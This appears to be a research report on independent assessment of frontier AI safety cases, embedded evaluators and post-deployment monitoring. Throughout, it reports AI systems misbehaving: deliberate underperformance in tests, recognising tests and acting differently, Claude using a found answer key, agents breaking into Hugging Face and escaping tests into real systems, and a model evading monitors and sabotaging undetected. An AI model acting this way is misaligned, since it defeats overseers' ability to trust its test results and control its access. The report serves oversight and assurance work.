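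For the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone can never give enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm, because such systems typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993.

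The reviewers want developers to state the decision a case supports, the exact version of the system, the weakest parts of the argument and the evidence that would overturn it. They also recommend listing the organisation as the case's author, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise named colleagues. They advise other reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis.

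The reviewers believe their work proves that outside review is valuable and feasible. It did find important gaps, though a second team might have found others.

### Was monitoring within reach?

The reviewers could see that the safety case barely covered monitoring after deployment, but they had no monitoring data to examine. DeepMind expects its conclusion to hold for the model's "immediate successors" over four months, but specifies no measurable sign that would end this period early.

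This is a serious gap because planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, so developers are working to increase both. Each new version is likely to have more of them, which weakens the claim, and somebody has to notice when it stops being true. DeepMind also gives no way to detect when its tests no longer distinguish a stealthy model from an incapable one.

The reviewers drew a model of the deployed system to show what a fuller description would contain. It has 11 components, including safety monitors, logs, incident response and the people who approve the work. They say DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself.

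The reviewers recommend that a safety case for a system in use define three things:

- the events that trigger a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment;
- the process for collecting data on odd behaviour and near misses, and for using them to update the hazard log;
- the limits beyond which the case no longer holds.

They also want outside reviewers to see sample logs, monitor outputs, examples of near misses and evidence that the controls were working in the setting the case describes. An assessor could then start to trace a claim through to a response. The published case contains the claim but almost none of the later steps, so the review cannot establish whether DeepMind's monitoring is good or bad.

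### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases in general. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it.

Feakins and colleagues think the main method missing from AI safety cases is through-life assurance, in which engineers maintain the safety case from design to disposal. Most work on AI safety cases instead concentrates on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Firing birds at a propeller is only one step in the argument that an engine is safe. They complain that AI developers tend to argue that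 a model is safe because tests did not find anything wrong with it.

Outside reviewers also criticize one published template for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. They fault another influential paper for proposing to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although a safety case is meant to fit one system in one context.

Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. The developer eliminates each hazard or reduces its risk, records the work in a hazard log, and has a named risk owner decide whether to accept what remains. Their worked example covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its goals, and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

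The example is only an illustration, assembled from published research. Feakins and colleagues concede that many numerical methods from safety engineering may not work well for systems this unpredictable. They also acknowledge that the usual calculation of risk, which combines probability with severity, seems to give an infinite risk for even a tiny probability of the end of humanity. They fall back on the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which still requires someone to judge what is reasonable.

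They accept that some AI safety cases already include monitoring after deployment, so their criticism is partly that the literature gives it too little attention. The DeepMind review found the same weakness in a real case. This supports their criticism, though the review, like their own work, drew heavily on traditional safety engineering.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had earlier criticised safety cases on different grounds. He argued that they harm people's thinking (he called these bad "epistemic effects") and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues read this as a criticism of badly made safety cases, but Greenblatt may equally have meant that even a well-made case distracts people from the evidence.

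Some outside assessors have since moved closer to the through-life view. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, when the developer is already using it internally. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model. This answers part of the objection from Feakins and colleagues, though Apollo did not present it as a reply to them.

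### Proposals for outside assessment

The narrowest of the main proposals is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published document describing how it will manage risks from its models. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from 2025, proposes that an independent party do this. The review is close to an audit, so a developer whose framework promises no monitoring can comply without doing any. The proposal leaves open how often reviews should happen, and offers "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" options.

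*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean both checking whether a company's claims are true and analysing its systems and practices, so its auditors also do what other industries call assessment. The paper proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's findings. The lowest level, AAL-1, would be the baseline, and AAL-2 would be a near-term goal for leading developers.

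*Frontier AI auditing* is the clearest proposal about continuing work. It recommends continuous monitoring, because AI systems change quickly, and audits of the whole organisation, not just one model. It also calls for limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and for a body to audit the auditors. Its higher levels are not yet technically feasible. Contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work. They know the practical problems, but their organisations could also gain from demand for audits.

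The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) what its members already do or have considered. It says outside assessors can confirm the developer's work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. To confirm the work, they can rerun the developer's tests, review the test design, or conduct a "holistic review" of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. A safety case review is of this last kind.

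The forum says developers bring in assessors when testing is most likely to give useful results, and that outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous level of capability. That timing makes more sense for testing a model than for monitoring, because people can stop reading alerts at any time, whether or not a new model is due.

### Reviews that have taken place

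METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had more access than DeepMind's reviewers. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

METR later reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section relied heavily on internal evidence, including tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, but the report only summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot check.

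The most direct test of monitoring came in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested whether the monitoring would notice a problem, but it could not show how often real problems occur.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several participants. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. Participants also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participant then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

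METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when developers release new models. That would bring it closer to the work of a defence auditor who stays on while a system is in service. But METR depends on participants to keep taking part and to agree to what it discloses.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated together. This let outsiders study what a system had done in operation, which a test before release cannot show.

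According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the assessment team had two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt, who was on the team, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

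The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, but it weakens their findings, because access to records is not enough if nobody has time to read them. They also started from an incident that had already been discovered, so their work could not show how many others OpenAI's monitoring had missed. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that allegation.

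METR has also taken on an investigation at Anthropic, where Claude models escaped from cybersecurity tests and got into real organisations' systems. The investigation was still under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By late November, both companies had announced their first arrangements.

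| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Lowest of three levels of access |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | At an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
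| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; later, the monitors | Second part only preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the pledge. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Reuters reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

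METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. There are good privacy reasons for withholding customer data, but doing so limits what METR can find out about monitoring after release. METR may be able to examine how the monitors work, but presumably cannot read a sample of customers' conversations to see what the monitors missed.

OpenAI, which named its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, sets tighter terms. It may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

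Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

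Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That is hard to dispute on the published terms, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have normal access.

Two of the OpenAI projects concern monitoring. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. In the first stage it will have access to the monitoring systems and to behaviour they flagged. Flagged behaviour alone cannot show what the monitors missed. METR will be able to sample the training run itself as well as the monitoring records, so it can look for failures that no monitor caught, although a training run differs from ordinary use by customers.

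Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. It may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises insights for the public as well as OpenAI. In November these were still plans, so it was too early to judge whether they would work.

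Commercial ties are another concern. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work.

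### What the law requires

The embedded programmes are voluntary. In the White House Accord of September 2026, leading developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

Legislation has so far required more disclosure than auditing. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As enacted, it does not require them to hire an auditor.

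The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, commits its signatories to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, for example if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories also commit to monitor models after release and give outside evaluators access to the models for that purpose. Evaluators can use this access to look for new failures, but they also need the monitoring records to check whether the developer noticed earlier ones.

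## Which assessment practices carry over to frontier AI?

Suppose an AI developer wants to claim that it adequately controls the use of its chatbot for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their passwords. An automated monitor reads every conversation and flags attempts to write phishing emails. A small team reviews the flags and suspends accounts. In its safety case, the developer claims that the monitor flags at least 90 per cent of attempts.

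An external assessor could try the practices that rail, defence and automotive assessors use. Each practice worked there because of some condition that may not hold at an AI developer.

| Practice | What made it work | Does that hold for frontier AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by someone other than the developer | A powerful customer needs the system to be safe | Only for large buyers, such as governments | Transferable with changes |
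| Access to underlying records | The contract grants access, and other people hold some of the records | Partly: the developer holds nearly all the logs, and many are private | Transferable with changes |
| Vertical slices | Each step leaves a record | Yes, if the developer keeps the records | Transferable |
| Undisclosed sampling plan | The company cannot predict what the assessor will check | Rarely, and the model may also recognise a test | Transferable with changes |
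| Tracking findings to closure | The system stays in use long enough to fix and recheck | No, because models change every few months | Transferable with changes |
| Formal transfer of conditions to deployers | A known operator accepts each condition and can meet it | For some business customers, but not for the public | Not transferable to public use |
| Failure-rate statistics | Many similar units fail in ways that people notice and count | For monitors that an assessor can test, but not for severe harms | Transferable with changes for monitors only |

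### Who appoints the assessor

The Ministry of Defence can appoint a defence auditor because it buys the equipment and can write the auditor's access into the contract. A frontier developer designs and runs its model and sells it to millions of customers, few of whom have enough influence to demand the same. So developers choose their own assessors, which experts told Reuters is a concern. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company. That removes one reason to be lenient, but evaluators may still be lenient because they want to be invited back.

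*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several substitutes for an independent customer. Governments or an industry fund could pay for audits, and a regulator could keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies. Rotation makes it harder for auditors to become too friendly with a developer, but it loses what they have learned about its systems. There may be too few qualified auditors to rotate, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

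Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, which is the closest match to the defence arrangement. A tax office buying the chatbot could appoint its own assessor and refuse to pay if the developer withheld the monitoring records. The assessor would have no automatic right to examine how other customers use the chatbot, so a regulator or a fund would still have to appoint someone to do that.

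### Access to the records

A defence auditor can compare the contractor's records with those of the army workshops, but an AI developer holds nearly all the logs itself. These logs can be more complete than a mechanic's notes because software records each conversation automatically. However, the developer decides what the software records and how long to keep it.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research cover code, data and the results of training runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because they might be unfavourable, a useful promise that Apollo may find hard to check.

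Assessors also use documents and developers' answers to their questions as evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Answers help an assessor understand a system, but they are weaker evidence than logs because the developer writes them for the assessor.

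An assessor could test whether the logs are complete by making 50 phishing attempts from ordinary accounts, keeping copies, and then looking for them in the developer's records. This is like checking the railway's failure count against the failed units on a workshop shelf, and it doesn't require reading any customer's conversations. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who do this kind of work in good faith.

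The assessor also needs a list of every place where the model runs and the monitors that cover each one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its monitor of the models' reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The monitor was not running at the time, so an assessor who read only its alerts would have found nothing wrong.

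Privacy is a harder problem for frontier AI than for railways, where fault records seldom contain personal data. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data. An assessor could read only the conversations that customers agree to share, but people writing phishing emails are unlikely to agree. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Before relying on such summaries, an assessor should test the summarising tool on conversations whose contents they already know.

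### Internal audit can reach what outsiders cannot

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Monitoring belongs mainly to the audit of systems, in which auditors check whether the logs capture the right events, alerts lead to action and the response team can contain an incident. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills.

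The main argument for letting internal audit replace outside assessment is that employees can examine customer data and model designs without sending them outside the company, and they are there all year. ISO 26262 also offers a precedent, since it lets a carmaker's own employee assess even an ASIL D system if that person's department is independent enough.

Carmakers face authorities that test vehicles and order recalls, but frontier developers have no close equivalent. Outsiders may also distrust an internal audit because the company is assessing itself. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat internal audit as a complement to external review. They favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

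In defence, the auditor can use the contractor's audits as a baseline. Similarly, an external assessor of a phishing monitor could pick 500 unflagged conversations at random by number and have internal auditors read them and report how many were phishing attempts. The assessor could secretly add 20 phishing attempts of their own to see how many the internal auditors recognised.

This depends on developers having internal auditors who do such work. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of assurance beyond narrow technical areas, such as tests of particular abilities and security certificates.

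### Vertical slices

A vertical slice should work at least as well at an AI developer as on a railway. The assessor picks one phishing attempt and checks when the monitor flagged it, how long it waited for review, what the reviewer decided and when the account lost access. They can then check whether the same person opened another account the next day. On a railway, the equivalent records might be spread across a supplier, an operator and a maintenance company.

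The method still works when use is open-ended, because each slice tests one chain and is not meant to cover every hazard. Choosing the slices is harder, however, since nobody has a complete list of what people might do with a chatbot.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that came close to taking slices. The reviewers developed four pathways to severe harm but had no internal records with which to trace them. They also described "precursor pathways", in which one model weakens the developer's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. To check such a pathway, an assessor has to follow the slice from one model version to the next.

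### Keeping the sample secret

If a railway does not know which depot the assessor will visit, it has to keep all its depots in order. An assessor embedded at an AI developer, however, agrees the scope in advance and usually works on the developer's computers, so staff may be able to see which files the assessor opens.

The assessor can still disclose the scope while keeping the selection secret. The developer could first hand over a fixed list of conversation numbers, with a digital fingerprint of each record that would reveal any later change. The assessor would then draw numbers at random. The assessor could also make test attempts from ordinary accounts and spread them over several weeks, so that staff cannot give them special treatment.

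A railway assessor only has to keep the test plan from people, because a trackside unit responds in the same way whoever tests it. An AI model may respond differently depending on who is testing it, so the assessor may have to keep the plan from the model as well.

### When the model recognises a test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking a web research test, worked out which test, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a test can measure something other than what its designers intended.

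Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The study did not measure whether models think about this unprompted or change their behaviour.

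Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise they are being tested, including when their output does not mention it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from one coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed this reasoning, and fewer when they added it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites an experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites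 research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. It also notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in conditions like real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its safety case includes the claim that it schemes in at most 10 per cent of real uses. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent and the claim is false.

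An average over testing and real use cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use can have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. More tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference, but records of real use might, so assessors have another reason to ask for monitoring data.

Because a model may behave differently in tests than in use, bad test results are stronger evidence than good ones. If a model helps with phishing in a test, assessors know that it can help, at least under those conditions, but a model that refuses in a test may not refuse in use.

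The phishing monitor may also flag the assessor's test attempts more easily than real ones if the test attempts look artificial. The assessor could base them on real attempts, with the names changed, and check whether the monitor gives both kinds similar scores.

### Closing findings when the model keeps changing

A railway can fix a fault in its trackside units, and the assessor can check the same units a year later. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a major AI model is released roughly every 110 days. A developer could close a finding because it has withdrawn the model, even though the next model uses the same monitor with the same blind spot.

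The assessor should therefore record the finding against the monitoring system, and the developer should retest it at each release before anyone closes the finding. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would review slow-moving matters, such as governance, periodically, add extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and run automated checks in between.

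Someone also has to be able to insist on a fix. A railway can do this by refusing to accept a system. An external assessor of AI can usually only publish the problem, and sometimes can't do even that. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish, so an unresolved finding from one of them could stay private indefinitely.

### Passing conditions to deployers

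A supplier of axle counters can pass a maintenance condition to a railway because the railway is a known company with technicians, a budget and a legal duty to control the hazard. Most people who use a chatbot have none of these. Clicking "I agree" does not show that a user has understood a condition, and someone writing phishing emails will ignore it, so when the public uses a chatbot, the developer has to control the hazard.

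The practice can work for a large business customer. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on the developer's model and runs it on its own servers, where the developer's monitor cannot read the conversations. The developer could require the bank to run an equivalent monitor and report what it finds. The assessor should look for the same evidence as on a railway: the bank's own evaluation of the hazard, a named person responsible and a budget for reviewing flags.

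Written acceptance of conditions can also work inside the developer. If the safety case assumes that a monitor covers every long-running agent, each research team that runs agents should accept that condition in writing. Better still, the software could prevent an agent from starting without the monitor, since a busy team may forget the condition.

### A test with 29 attempts

Failure-rate statistics require countable events. An assessor can count how often the phishing monitor flags a test attempt, so statistics can support the claim of at least 90 per cent.

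Suppose the assessor submits 29 independent, representative attempts and the monitor flags them all. If its true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of this would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^29 = 0.047

With a lower true rate, the chance would be smaller still. A monitor that falls short of the claim would therefore pass less than 5 per cent of the time, and the result supports the claim at 95 per cent confidence. With 28 attempts, the chance would be 0.9^28 = 0.052, which is slightly too high. In general, the assessor needs the smallest whole number n for which:

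n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4

The test needs few attempts but is strict. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would flag all 29 attempts only about 23 per cent of the time. An assessor who wants to allow one miss has to plan for 46 attempts from the start. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent would take 299 attempts without a miss.

### What the 29 attempts do not cover

The result applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Suppose all 29 were single requests in English, and that the monitor flags 99 per cent of such attempts but only 40 per cent of those spread over several innocent-looking requests. If a fifth of real attempts are spread out in this way, the overall rate is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 40 = 87 per cent and the claim is false, yet the monitor would still pass the test about 75 per cent of the time. The attempts must also be independent, and 29 rewordings of one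 email would not be, since the monitor might flag them all for the same reason.

Testing a relay does not change how it fails, but people adapt to a monitor. Someone whose account is suspended may try different wording until it works, then share it. The assessor should therefore draw new test attempts from recent cases and include some from people who are trying hard to evade the monitor.

The result does not carry over to a later version of the chatbot or the monitor, because either change could alter the monitor's input or what it flags. With a release every 110 days, repeating the test each time would take about 100 attempts a year. That is practical, so a developer would need a good reason to skip the test.

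The test also does not show whether anyone acted on the flags, and a monitor that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are phishing attempts, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The review team would get about 100,000 flags a day, of which only about one in 1,100 would be a real attempt. The assessor should follow the 29 flags to see how many reached a reviewer, how long that took and how many accounts were suspended.

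Severe harms are much harder to assess. An assessor cannot run 29 real attempts to build a weapon, and the history of harm from the newest models is short. A popular chatbot may handle billions of requests, but a criminal who gets useful help will not report it, and the harm may come months later. If the reporting fraction is close to zero, billions of requests with no reported harm provide very little evidence. For these harms, statistics can support claims about individual safeguards, such as the monitor, but not about how often the harm will happen.

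### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought as well as its answers and actions. This can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but only as long as the text is informative.

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need to write out its reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. They propose one indicator for each condition. They found that each indicator has been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the three reports all five.

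Recent reports raise concerns about how well frontier models can be monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still legible, and Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns.

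One possible cause is a "looped" design, which runs the same layers of a model several times before the model writes the next piece of text, so more of the reasoning can happen without being written down. Press reports say Astra uses such a design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models with different numbers of loops. More loops made the written reasoning less informative on three of eight tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

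Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may omit important parts of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures, though only for harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

An assessor needs to know the monitor's detection rate for each model before treating a drop in alerts as a drop in misbehaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If it caught only 40 for Astra, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times and been detected at the same rate, or 100 times and been detected at half that rate.

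### Do safety cases suit AI at all?

All these practices depend on there being a safety case worth assessing. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's call to collect evidence instead. They also discuss an objection from Bowen and colleagues, who say that under a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, evaluators can stop testing once they have confirmed one convincing safety case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this objection misreads defence practice, where safety work continues until the equipment is retired. The in-service duties in Def Stan 00-56 support their reply. But people can misuse a safety case in the way the objection describes, as happened with the Nimrod. Safety engineers call a case that nobody reads after release "shelf-ware".

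Open-ended use is a more basic difficulty, because a safety case has to specify the use it covers. A developer could argue that there are things the model cannot do however it is used, as DeepMind did, but such arguments weaken as models become more capable. Feakins and colleagues think how a company works then matters more. They criticise earlier research for suggesting that arguments about organisational culture apply only to less capable systems.

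Safety cases seem to suit AI best when the claim is narrow. An assessor can test the claim "the monitor flags at least 90 per cent of phishing attempts" again after the next release because it specifies a system, a hazard and a number, while "the model is safe" has no comparable measure. A developer can support the broad claim with many narrow ones, but someone still has to argue that the list includes every important hazard, and no sampling method can settle that.
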